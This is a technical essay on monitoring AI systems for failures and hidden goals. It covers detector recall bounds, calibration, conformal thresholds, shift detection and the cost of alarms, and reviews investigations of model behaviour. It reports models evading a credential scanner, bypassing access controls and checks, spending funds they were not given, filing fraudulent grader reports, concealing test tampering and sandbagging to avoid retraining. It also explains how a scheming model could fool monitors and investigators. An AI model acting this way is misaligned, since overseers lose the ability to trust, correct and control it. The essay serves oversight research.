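With r = 0.2 and n = 20, the probability is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Even a weak detector will probably catch a system that has to act often, provided somebody recognises the true alarm among the false ones. If one act can do the damage, the probability is only 20%.

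A similar argument limits how common failures can be. Suppose the true failure rate is p. Each case then produces a true alarm with probability rp, and the chance of no true alarms in N cases is

(1 − rp)ᴺ ≈ e^(−rpN)

This falls to 5% when rpN is about 3, because ln 20 ≈ 3.0. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after N cases with no true alarms is therefore

p ≤ 3 / (rN)

With 10,000 quiet cases, the bound is about 1 in 3,000 if recall is 0.9 and 1 in 333 if recall is 0.1. Multiplying both sides by N shows that the cases could contain an average of up to 3/r failures even if the detector stays silent, whatever the value of N. More quiet cases therefore lower the possible failure rate but not the number of failures that may have been missed, which falls only with better recall.

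By the same arithmetic, a detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise too many in use. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, which read the full text of each session, flagged none of 825 harmless sessions. Its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%, and at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, as few as 2% of its alarms could then be correct. To show that a detector meets Axelsson's target false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 harmless cases without a single false alarm. The detector's perfect score was also partly due to its having learned how the test data was generated. On the second benchmark, it did no better than chance.

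A detector that raises no alarms over a very large number of cases may have low recall. With a false positive rate of 2%, a detector would raise about 200 false alarms in 10,000 cases. One that raises none must have a much stricter threshold, which can reduce recall. The AgentDecept probe lost two thirds of its recall when its allowed false positive rate fell from 2% to 1%.

Both formulas assume that the detector has the same chance of catching every failure, independently of the others. This assumption can be false even if the system doesn't act strategically. A recall of 0.2 might mean that the detector always catches one method in five and never catches the other four. A system that picked a method at random and used it 20 times would then have a 20% chance of being caught, rather than the 99% that independence would imply.

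The assumption fails completely if a system acts only when it expects the detector to miss the act, because r is then the recall on the acts the system chooses. If a detector catches 90% of failures in a test but only 0.1% of these chosen acts, its chance of catching at least one of 20 is about 2%. At that recall, 10,000 cases without an alarm are consistent with a failure rate of up to 30%.

OpenAI described a small example in its July 2026 account of a long-running model. A scanner blocked the model's attempt to use a credential to retrieve other systems' private solutions. The model then disguised the credential, stating in its reasoning that it did so to keep the scanner from recognising it.

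Silence can also mean that the detector is working as a deterrent. A system that holds back because it expects to be caught does no harm as long as it expects that. The alarm record looks the same whether or not the system is holding back, so a developer would have to observe it where it believes nobody is watching.

### OpenAI's monitored coding sessions

In March 2026 OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring its own coding agents. According to the trade publication IT Brief Australia, the monitor covered tens of millions of internal sessions. No real session triggered the highest severity level, meant for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system.

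If we take 10 million sessions as a conservative figure, the bound depends on recall as follows:

| Recall on scheming | Upper bound on the rate | Possible number of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 3 million | about 3 |
| 1% | 1 in 33,000 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 3,300 | about 3,000 |

The first row would be very reassuring, but without natural examples of strategic deception, which Smith and colleagues say are missing, nobody knows which row applies. The moderate alerts do show that the monitor raises an alarm at most about once in 10,000 sessions. That low rate is good for precision, but it doesn't show how much recall is lost.

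OpenAI had one check on recall. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. If employees had reported 30 interactions, flagging all of them would put recall above about 90% for that kind of case. But people noticed these failures without the monitor's help, and a scheming model would presumably try to hide from both people and the monitor, so the record is better evidence about clumsy misbehaviour than about scheming.

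*Misalignment monitoring*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, rightly describes a flag as a sign that an agent's actions need review, not as proof that it disobeyed, and warns that monitoring can miss problems.

In September, OpenAI disclosed six serious incidents under a new framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October, its disclosure page listed 19, most of which had happened in May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four most recently disclosed all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. It rated two of the four as critical. In one of those, a model got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

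These incidents are consistent with the March report, since most came later and the ones Forlini describes in detail look more like excessive persistence at a task than coherent scheming. But the March figures covered only coding sessions, and several of the disclosed incidents happened during testing. The bound 3/(rN) applies only to the kind of session that was monitored. OpenAI says it has now extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic.

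Some of the late discoveries probably had little to do with evasion. The reasoning of the model that took the hospital data included repeated questions about whether its actions were ethical. Another model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that testers hadn't given it, and its reasoning included a question about whether it had permission. A monitor that read the reasoning would have had plenty of evidence in both cases.

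Public lists of incidents have the same blind spot on a larger scale. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies mostly on public reports and warns that companies may have failed to report, or to catch, much more severe cases. Large counts also need caution. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Until someone checks them, these episodes are only alarms, and the number of real failures among them depends on the alarms' precision, which nobody has published.

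In the most recent incident on OpenAI's page, from 6 October, a model that the company uses as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. When a detector is a language model, its silence is evidence that there is no failure only if the model reports what it finds.

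## Can a detector's score be read as a probability?

Many detectors give each case a score between 0 and 1. This score can be read as the probability of failure only if the detector is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 are failures. A detector can rank cases very well without being calibrated, and good calibration on a test set can disappear when the base rate of failures changes.

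### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. For a detector, one sorts the cases into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and compares each bin's average score with the share of failures in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share of failures in bin b − average score in bin b|

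Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. Many studies, including Guo's, use a close variant that compares a model's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right.

Suppose 20 of 100 cases are failures, and a detector scores every failure at 0.95 and every other case at 0.60. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but

ECE = 0.2 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.8 × |0 − 0.60| = 0.49

A detector that scores every case at 0.20 has an ECE of 0 because 20% of the cases are failures. But its AUROC is 0.5 because identical scores can't separate failures from other cases.

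In real detectors, good calibration and good detection don't always occur together. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting invented content, the best-calibrated method had an ECE of 0.083 but an AUROC of 0.527, barely better than guessing. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested models that screen prompts and replies for harmful content. On jailbreak prompts, the best of them had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

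Poor calibration is often easy to repair with labelled cases. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling works surprisingly well. It divides the logarithm of a score's odds by a constant chosen using labelled cases kept out of training. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the constant was 1.69, which would turn a score of 0.9 into about 0.79. The scores stay in the same order and none crosses 0.5, so the detector's accuracy doesn't change.

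Correcting scores using labelled cases assumes that later cases will resemble them. That assumption can fail for ordinary errors, even when nothing is trying to evade the detector. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested five models that return a probability with each verdict. Their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.083 to 0.187, and they were mostly overconfident. The dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model only 15%, so a correction fitted to one kind of error may well be wrong for another.

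A low ECE can also mislead when failures are rare. Suppose a detector correctly scores 9,990 of 10,000 cases near 0 and scores the other ten at 0.9, but only one of those ten is a failure. Those ten scores are far too high, yet they add only 0.001 × |0.1 − 0.9| = 0.0008 to the ECE. Guo and colleagues also describe maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which would be 0.8 here. This measure is more useful for rare failures, although ten cases give a noisy estimate.

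### Correcting for a new base rate

A detector calibrated on a test set where half the cases are failures will give scores that are too high wherever failures are less common. Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

Prior odds are the base rate divided by one minus the base rate, so they are 1 for the half-and-half test set. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and the correction gives:

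| Base rate in use | Prior odds | Corrected odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 1/4 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 1/99 | 0.091 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1/9,999 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that the original score has to be calibrated before the correction is applied. If only 75% of the test cases scored at 0.9 were failures, the true odds of failure were 3 to 1, and the corrected probability at a 1% base rate is about 3%, not the 8% you would get by taking the 0.9 at face value.

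When failures are very rare, tiny differences between high scores matter. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a score of 0.999 corresponds to a probability of about 9%, and a score of 0.9999 to 50%. To tell those two scores apart on the test set, a developer would need many thousands of labelled cases to determine whether one in a thousand or one in ten thousand of the top-scoring cases is harmless.

### When failures change their scores

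The correction assumes that the mix of failures and failure-free cases has changed but the distribution of scores within each group has not. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, give medicine as a setting where this is reasonable, because diseases cause symptoms. In a pandemic, more patients have the disease, but it may still produce the same symptoms.

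Suppose that on a half-and-half test set, 90% of failures score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, while 90% of failure-free cases score 0.1 and the rest score 0.9. Both scores are then perfectly calibrated. The detector now scores 1,000 new cases, 200 of them failures:

| | Failures | Failure-free cases | Share that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.9, failures as in the test | 180 | 80 | 69% |
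| Scored 0.1, failures as in the test | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| Scored 0.9, failures have adapted | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Scored 0.1, failures have adapted | 180 | 720 | 20% |

The first two rows match the correction exactly. In the last two, failures have changed so that only 10% of them score 0.9, and a case is equally likely to be a failure whichever score it gets. A developer who still applied the correction would read a score of 0.1 as a 2.7% risk when the real risk is 20%.

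The same change can ruin an estimate of the base rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe methods that estimate the new base rate from unlabelled cases, under the same assumption. For a detector with recall r and false positive rate f, a simple version is

base rate = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

If the detector flags every case scored 0.9, r is 0.9 and f is 0.1. When failures resemble those in the test, it flags 26% of cases and the formula correctly gives 20%. Once the failures change in ways that escape the detector, it flags 10% and the formula gives 0, so the developer would conclude there were no failures when there were 200.

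Labelling a fresh sample would reveal the problem, and this is often practical for ordinary errors. An editor could look up 100 references that a checker had scored at 0.9. The margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 69% from 20%. The editor could also check some low-scoring references, and could repeat the check whenever the checker or the papers change, without needing to know why the scores shifted.

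For hidden goals, there are few or no confirmed natural cases to label, and an opponent can change how its failures score after the developer has taken the sample. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope for lie detectors, that they provide useful evidence in an audit alongside other tools. This only requires detectors to rank cases moderately well. The strong hope is that detectors can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has this goal" with at least 95% probability. That requires trustworthy probabilities, and Cooney and colleagues judge it well out of reach for current methods.

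### What ordinary traffic can calibrate

The false positive rate depends only on failure-free cases, which are plentiful for both kinds of detector, so developers can calibrate it without any labelled failures. For example, Zhang and colleagues set their probes' thresholds on neutral turns, and Cooney and colleagues set theirs on ordinary chat replies.

Even this requires care about what counts as one case. Cooney and colleagues found, for example, that the released code for the earlier deception probe set the threshold from the scores of single tokens pooled across replies, although the probe judged each reply by its average score.

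Conformal prediction gives such thresholds a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a version that works as follows, if higher scores are more suspicious:

1. Score n failure-free cases that played no part in training the detector.
2. Score the new case, and count how many of the n cases score at least as high. Call this number k.
3. Compute p = (k + 1) / (n + 1).
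4. Flag the case if p is at or below a chosen limit α.

If the new case is failure-free, the chance of a false alarm is at most α, however good or bad the detector is. This guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the n earlier ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. With 999 earlier cases and α = 1%, the procedure flags a new case if its score ranks in the top ten of the 1,000. An exchangeable case has a 10 in 1,000 chance of ranking that high.

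A p of 0.01 means that about 1% of ordinary cases would score this high, not that the case has a 1% chance of being failure-free. Calculating the probability of failure also requires the base rate of failures and the scores that failures receive.

With n failure-free cases, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1 in 100,000, Axelsson's target for intrusion detection, needs at least 99,999 such cases. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, the true false positive rate for one particular set will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version that holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, but it sometimes lowers recall.

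The supposedly ordinary traffic may also contain undetected failures. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that this usually lowers recall and leaves the false positive rate below its limit. Suppose 50 of the 999 cases are hidden failures that score higher than every ordinary case. To be flagged, a new failure of the same kind must rank in the top ten of the 51 failures, so the detector catches only about 20% of them. If hidden failures score lower than ordinary cases, the false positive rate can exceed its limit, but in this example their bound limits it to about 1.05% instead of 1%.

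Their remedy is to label a small number of the highest-scoring calibration cases, perhaps 50, and remove the confirmed failures. Someone could do that fairly quickly for invented references, but for hidden goals the same labelling problem arises. Deleting the most suspicious cases without checking them can push the false positive rate well above the limit.

Conformal prediction can also return a set of verdicts, which might be "failure", "no failure" or both. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the standard guarantee that the set contains the right verdict at least, say, 90% of the time. The guarantee is an average over all cases, so a detector that always returns "no failure" satisfies it when failures are rare.

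A stricter version sets a separate threshold for each verdict, so its guarantee holds for failures considered separately and still holds if the base rate changes. But it needs at least 19 labelled failures before it can rule out "failure" with a 95% guarantee, and these must be exchangeable with the failures that occur in use. A fresh sample of invented references could meet that condition, but there is little reason to expect planted goals to resemble natural ones that closely, and failures that adapt after calibration will not meet it.

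### Detecting a shift in the scores

A monitor might at least detect when a detector's scores no longer resemble those from calibration. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this on four classifiers that score prompts for harm. The possible opponent is again a user, not the model.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as rephrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. It raised an alarm if the gap between the two distributions exceeded a threshold chosen using streams without a shift. Four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions gave 800 runs.

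The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run. Leong counted 694 of the runs (86.8%) as valid detections, excluding those where the alarm came before the shift or where a matching stream without a shift also triggered an alarm. With the shorter window, valid alarms came an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift.

This is easier than noticing that a classifier has become less accurate, because the new prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones were all harmless. The monitor raises the same alarm whether harmful prompts have become more common, which the base-rate correction can handle, or now score differently, which the correction can't handle.

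After an alarm, Leong tried to restore conformal sets meant to contain the right verdict 90% of the time. The method gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new traffic. For rephrased harmful prompts, the share of sets containing the right verdict was:

| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
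| Llama Guard | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting did almost nothing for three of the four detectors. The model that estimated the weights could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old prompt the same minimum weight. Compressing its data to 32 numbers per prompt fixed much of this problem for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on published jailbreaks, raising Llama Guard's figure from 55.5% to 88.5%. Leong reports these results as measurements, without a guarantee. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the later ones counted as harmful, so the drop reflects the change of label as well as the new wording.

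Other methods adjust their thresholds as labels arrive, but *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) notes that human labels may be costly in safety monitoring. In its test, the accuracy of a classifier trained only on plain prompts fell from 79% to 59% on adversarial rewrites.

A change in harmless traffic can also break exchangeability. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the monitor's false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. A developer can deal with this by recalibrating on representative traffic, which again requires no examples of failures.

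Recalibration would not have helped with 22 adversarial prompts that had been altered so that DeBERTa scored them as safe, because their scores looked like those of harmless traffic. DeBERTa's monitor missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard, which the alterations did not target, gave the same prompts an average score of about 0.77, compared with 0.05 for harmless ones, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. These counts are not reliable detection rates, because the runs reused the same 22 prompts and the test setup had cut off the alteration in four of them.

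Comparing two classifiers' scores for each prompt worked better. In a separate test, Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 altered prompts that DeBERTa had scored as safe. But when an attacker targeted two closely related classifiers at once, both scores ended below 0.5 for 11 of 20 prompts.

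## What does a false alarm cost, and how is a mistake told from a hidden goal?

Even with a well-calibrated probability, whether to act on an alarm also depends on how much harm would come from acting needlessly and how much would come from letting a real failure through.

### When is an alarm worth acting on?

Let p be the probability of a failure, C_FP the cost of acting when there is none, and C_FN the extra loss from failing to act when there is one. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

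p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Here are some invented examples:

| Decision | Cost of acting needlessly | Cost of failing to act | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck an answer | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Investigate a model for a hidden goal | 10,000 | 10 million | 0.001 |
| Withdraw the model | 5 million | 10 million | 0.33 |

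An answer with a 10% chance of being wrong is worth rechecking, although it is probably right. A model with a 1% chance of having a hidden goal is well worth investigating, but the evidence is far too weak to justify withdrawing the model.

High stakes can therefore justify acting on alarms that are nearly always false. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a detector caught 90 failures in a million cases but raised 19,998 false alarms. Only 0.45% of its alarms were correct, but that is more than four times the threshold for an investigation. If each alarm needed its own investigation and the costs were in dollars, investigating the false alarms would cost about $200 million, while catching the failures would save about $900 million.

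But few teams could carry out 20,000 investigations. If a team had time for 1,000 and the detector gave only a yes or no, it would have to choose alarms at random and would reach four or five of the 90 failures. If the detector gave a graded score, the team could investigate the 1,000 highest-scoring cases. Either way, the number of reviewers limits how many alarms are investigated, and the cost rule no longer determines which ones.

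A cheaper check in between can help, much as the Gemini cascade saved money by sending only uncertain requests to a language model. Suppose a second detector passes on 80% of the flagged failures and 5% of the false alarms. That leaves 72 failures and about 1,000 false alarms, which the team could nearly handle. The second detector dismisses about 19,000 cases, including 18 failures. Each has a 0.095% chance of being a failure, just below the threshold, so the cost rule would have dismissed them too.

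The rule also assumes that an investigation gets the right answer. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, reported that human auditors separated sabotaged from honest research with an AUROC of 0.59, not significantly better than chance. If an investigation costs c, a missed failure costs L, and the investigation finds a real failure only with probability q, then it is worthwhile when

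p > c / (q × L)

With q = 0.1, the threshold for investigating a model rises from 0.1% to 1%, so the alarm with a 0.45% chance of being correct no longer justifies an investigation.

The costs are easier to estimate for errors than for hidden goals. A company can find out what a wrong answer typically costs it in refunds or staff time, but nobody has comparable records for hidden goals, and the threshold for investigating depends heavily on the cost we guess. If a missed hidden goal would cost $1 billion instead of $10 million, the threshold falls to about 1 in 100,000. In the example above, even a case without an alarm has about a 1 in 98,000 chance of being a failure, so following the rule would mean investigating every case, and it would not help in deciding where to start.

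### What does each kind of alarm set off?

An error alarm usually concerns one output, which someone can recheck, correct or have the system withhold. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the system withholds every answer that a detector flags. If the detector has a recall of 65% and a false positive rate of 10%, the system withholds 130 wrong answers and 80 right ones. Of the remaining 790 answers, 70 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 9%. Users lose 80 good answers to false alarms, which may be annoying but is easy to put right, and nobody has to work out why any particular answer was wrong.

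A hidden-goal alarm applies to every copy of the model, because all the copies share the same weights. If the alarm is right, the sessions that set off no alarm are suspect too. Suppose a model acts on its hidden goal in one session in 10,000 and has already run 10 million sessions. It has then acted on the goal in about 1,000 sessions, and correcting the flagged output fixes only one of them. If the alarm is wrong and the developer withdraws the model anyway, every user loses it.

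The shared weights could also ease the shortage of reviewers, because thoroughly investigating a few of 20,000 alarms about copies of one model might explain most of the rest. But reviewers would also apply a wrong conclusion to all of them.

A misconception learned in training also affects every copy of the model, so a developer who keeps seeing the same error will want to fix the model and not just the outputs. But the developer can learn how widespread the problem is by checking more outputs, and has no reason to suspect that the model behaves differently when someone looks.

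Responses to misbehaviour by agents tend to apply to the whole model. For example, in its alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic described renewed efforts to repair or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, along with more alignment training.

The right response depends on why the model acted as it did. Suppose a coding agent deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make the program faster, a filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them would probably be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter, and the developer would need much stronger and more expensive measures. Mistaking an error for a hidden goal wastes money on those measures and may make people slower to believe a later accusation that is true. Mistaking a hidden goal for an error leaves a dangerous model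 in use with a fix that doesn't work.

### How investigators look for a cause

The flagged action rarely reveals its own cause. *Model Incrimination* (2026) proposes a procedure for finding it, in a line of work that some researchers call model forensics:

1. Read the model's written reasoning and form hypotheses about why it acted as it did. The reasoning may not be faithful, but it is a rich source of ideas.
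2. Change the prompt or the environment so that the hypotheses predict different results, and run the model again.

Nobody can check the true cause afterwards, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments. It applies the procedure in six environments where models behave in worrying ways.

In one of them, the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a code library and save its work. The check found many old errors and blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the block without fixing the errors, contrary to its instructions. If it was avoiding effort, it should have bypassed the block less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, then when asked about the situation as an outsider, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone, but it never did.

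That makes an innocent misunderstanding unlikely, but it doesn't show that the model knew it was going against the user's wishes. The investigators therefore let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model with something to hide should choose a narrower review after taking a shortcut, and Kimi did not. *Model Incrimination* treats this as limited evidence of innocence, because Kimi might have had other reasons for not covering up the shortcut, such as finding the choice confusing or suspecting a test.

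### Concealing a tampered test

Aditya and Gerson used the same approach on a clearer case of deception. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had to complete a maths test and report anything suspicious. The files included a note from an earlier instance of R1. According to the note, that instance had swapped the questions for very easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 reported nothing suspicious in 46.9% of runs.

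R1 might not have thought the note was relevant to the question. To test this, the researchers changed the note so that the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it understood that the note was something to report.

An objection to autonomous weapons might also have caused the concealment. In a new version, a whistleblowing developer had done the tampering for the same reason, and R1's concealment rate fell to 7.4%. If the objection had been the main cause, changing who did the tampering should have made little difference. Other models' rates fell by at most half. R1 might also have trusted a note from itself more, but it expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%).

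Aditya and Gerson conclude that R1 was mainly keeping its behaviour consistent with its earlier self's. R1 remarked in its reasoning that the two were the same model and should act alike, which supports this conclusion. When the researchers regenerated the reasoning and rejected any sentence about the identity of the note's author, concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. This suggests that such sentences contributed to the concealment, but they don't fully explain it.

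Concealment fell considerably when the researchers removed the line "I hope you understand why I did this" from the note, so part of the effect may be a response to a direct appeal. The reason for the tampering also mattered, as the version done for fun shows.

R1 seems to have known its denial was false, so a lie detector would be right to flag it. But in the experiments, the denial was largely due to a note in the prompt, and there is little reason to think that R1 had a standing plan to deceive before the test. A developer could start by controlling what earlier instances of the model can leave for later ones.

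### Did o3 underperform on purpose?

The other investigation, into sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), led to a dispute that is still partly unresolved. In a test adapted from one by Apollo Research, the model answers ten arithmetic questions after reading in a document that a model scoring above 50% will not be deployed and will go through training to remove its knowledge of arithmetic. R1 sandbagged in 60.5% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6%.

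The obvious explanation is that the models were protecting their abilities or their chance of deployment. R1's reasoning suggested that it may have been trying to do what the user wanted, because its reasoning often raised the possibility that the user wanted it to do badly. According to the prompt, the purpose was to see whether the model could be deployed, and the document made a low score a condition of deployment.

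Aditya and Gerson tried two ways of removing this ambiguity without telling the model to do its best. In one, they deleted the sentence about deployment from the prompt, marked the consequences as a note for developers only, and made the document longer. In the other, they moved the consequences into a changelog, with a comment that the model was not supposed to see them but they still applied. With these clarifications, sandbagging fell to 4.2% for R1 and 0% for o3. They concluded that confusion about the user's wishes explained nearly all of the sandbagging in both models.

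A researcher who had worked on an earlier, larger study of o3 disagreed about that model. The earlier study varied both the prompt and the consequences of a high score, with 200 runs for each combination. When a high score led to something like an updated spreadsheet, lost points or a change in EU regulation, o3 did not sandbag significantly under any of seven prompts. It did sandbag when the consequences concerned its deployment or its abilities. If o3 had merely taken any stated consequence as a hint to do badly, it should have sandbagged in all of these cases.

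Aditya and Gerson's side replied that the sentence about deployment might cause confusion only when the consequences also concerned deployment. The critic then showed that o3 still sandbagged significantly under many prompts without that sentence. Aditya and Gerson's side accepted that this answered the objection and withdrew its claim that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour. It still defended the clarifications as a fair test because it had designed them for R1 and applied them to o3 without further adjustment. Both sides agreed that confusion could explain the results in this one environment.

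The critic seems to have the better argument about o3 in general. The drop to zero shows that the ambiguity was necessary for sandbagging in this environment, but not that it was the only cause. If a model sandbags only when it both wants to avoid the consequences and has an excuse for doing badly, removing either condition would bring the rate to zero. The critic also claimed only that concern about deployment explains at least some of the sandbagging.

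The critic also warned that some change to the prompt can nearly always make bad behaviour disappear, so investigators could keep concluding that a model was confused. The case against R1 is weaker because its full reasoning was available, unlike o3's, and repeatedly showed the confusion. But nobody in the exchange had run the larger set of variations on R1.

### How a change to the prompt can mislead

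In the sandbagging test, Aditya and Gerson first tried the most direct clarification, a sentence telling R1 that the goal was to measure its maximum mathematical ability. R1 still sandbagged in 50 of 143 runs (34.9%). It often acknowledged the sentence and then reasoned that the document's conditions mattered more. The sentence had failed to remove R1's confusion, but someone who looked only at the rate might have concluded that confusion was a minor factor.

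A change that removes one cause of a behavior can also introduce another. In another environment, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number from unreliable hints but could cheat by reading the file that contained it. Cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5% when the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of an assessment. But the casual version also led the model to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably increased cheating. Removing the assessment framing may therefore reduce cheating by more than the 20 points observed.

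Some causes have a noticeable effect only after others are removed. When Kimi K2.5 was asked to improve a company's email to investors, it often added a warning after finding out that the company's main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Changing the company's location from Myanmar to Sweden barely affected how often the model did this (65% against 59%). After the researchers removed several of the other reasons for concern, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%.

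Asking the model directly isn't a dependable alternative. After cheating in the number game, Kimi K2 Thinking called its method legitimate about 80% of the time, but it never did so when the researchers described the same behaviour as somebody else's.

### Do models respond to incentives?

Each of these investigations explains one behaviour in one setting. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute looked for a broader pattern. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its operators would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the model. They varied 12 features of the scenarios independently and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

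Six of the features were strategic, meaning they affect what a system pursuing its own goals would gain or risk. They included whether the model's goals conflict with the operators', whether the model faces replacement, and whether people will review its actions. The other six were non-strategic and included instructions to consult people when unsure, the amount of irrelevant text, and the date.

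The analysis estimates how much each feature multiplies the odds of an unsanctioned action:

odds = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the starting level for a given model and scenario, and each c is what one feature contributes. A feature that multiplies the odds by 1.5 raises a rate of 10% to about 14%.

To compare the two groups, the researchers measured how much better the formula fits the data with the strategic features alone (A), with the non-strategic ones alone (B) and with all 12 (C). The strategic share is

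(A − B + C) / 2C

If A is 60, B is 50 and C is 100, the share is 55%, the average of what the strategic features explain alone (60%) and what they add when the other features are already in the formula (50%).

The strategic share was slightly over half, and between 30% and 70% for most models. The strongest strategic features were being given a goal and having that goal conflict with the operators'. When these had a clear effect, they increased unsanctioned actions 92% of the time. More capable models did not respond more to the strategic features overall, although there was some evidence that they were more sensitive to goal conflict. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so the study doesn't cover the current generation.

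The figure of one half depends on which features the researchers chose, and they describe the division into strategic and non-strategic as a judgement call. UK AISI's summary of the work, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, nevertheless says the results support the view that earlier examples of bad behaviour partly reflect genuine misalignment. The paper itself is more cautious and acknowledges that it provides no direct evidence about the models' underlying decision-making.

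That caution seems right, because a response to a strategic feature can have an innocent cause. The threat to remove R1's knowledge of arithmetic would count as strategic, yet R1 seems to have taken it as a hint about what the user wanted. Similarly, in the study, goal conflict had especially large effects on recent Claude models in a scenario where the user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase. Not sending the email counted as "unsanctioned" behaviour, but the models often held back to ask the user for clarification.

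Surprisingly, the models were also about as likely to take an unsanctioned action when it couldn't achieve its purpose as when it could. A system carefully pursuing a goal should take such an action less often when it can't work. Järviniemi and colleagues see this result as some evidence against strongly goal-driven behaviour, but they often indicated only subtly whether the action could work, and they don't know whether the models detected this.

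### What if the model recognises the test?

These methods probably wouldn't work reliably on a model that recognises them and has a reason to mislead the investigator. They rely on comparing behaviour in two conditions, and such a model could behave the same way in both.

A model with a hidden goal could also make itself look confused by sandbagging only when it could blame an ambiguous instruction. If an investigator clarified the instruction, the model would lose its excuse and stop sandbagging. An honestly confused model would improve too, so the clarification that appeared to exonerate R1 and o3 could also exonerate a strategic model. Varying the consequences is a better test, because a confused model has less reason to respond to them. But a model that recognised the purpose of the experiment could sandbag equally often whatever the consequences, or not at all.

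Recognising a test can affect a model's results even when the model has no intention to mislead. The Claude 4.5 models in Järviniemi and colleagues' study often wrote that they might be in a test, and several of the strategic features changed the odds of this by up to a factor of two. For example, a scenario with goal conflict looks more like a test than one without. If behaviour changes when an investigator adds a conflict, the cause could be the conflict itself or the scenario's closer resemblance to a test.

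Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently when it says it suspects a test. In the investor email case, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned a possible test. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only suspicions that the model wrote down. Even detailed reasoning may not show whether a model suspects a test. OpenAI found that one model's elaborate reasoning about how it was being assessed made it difficult to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation.

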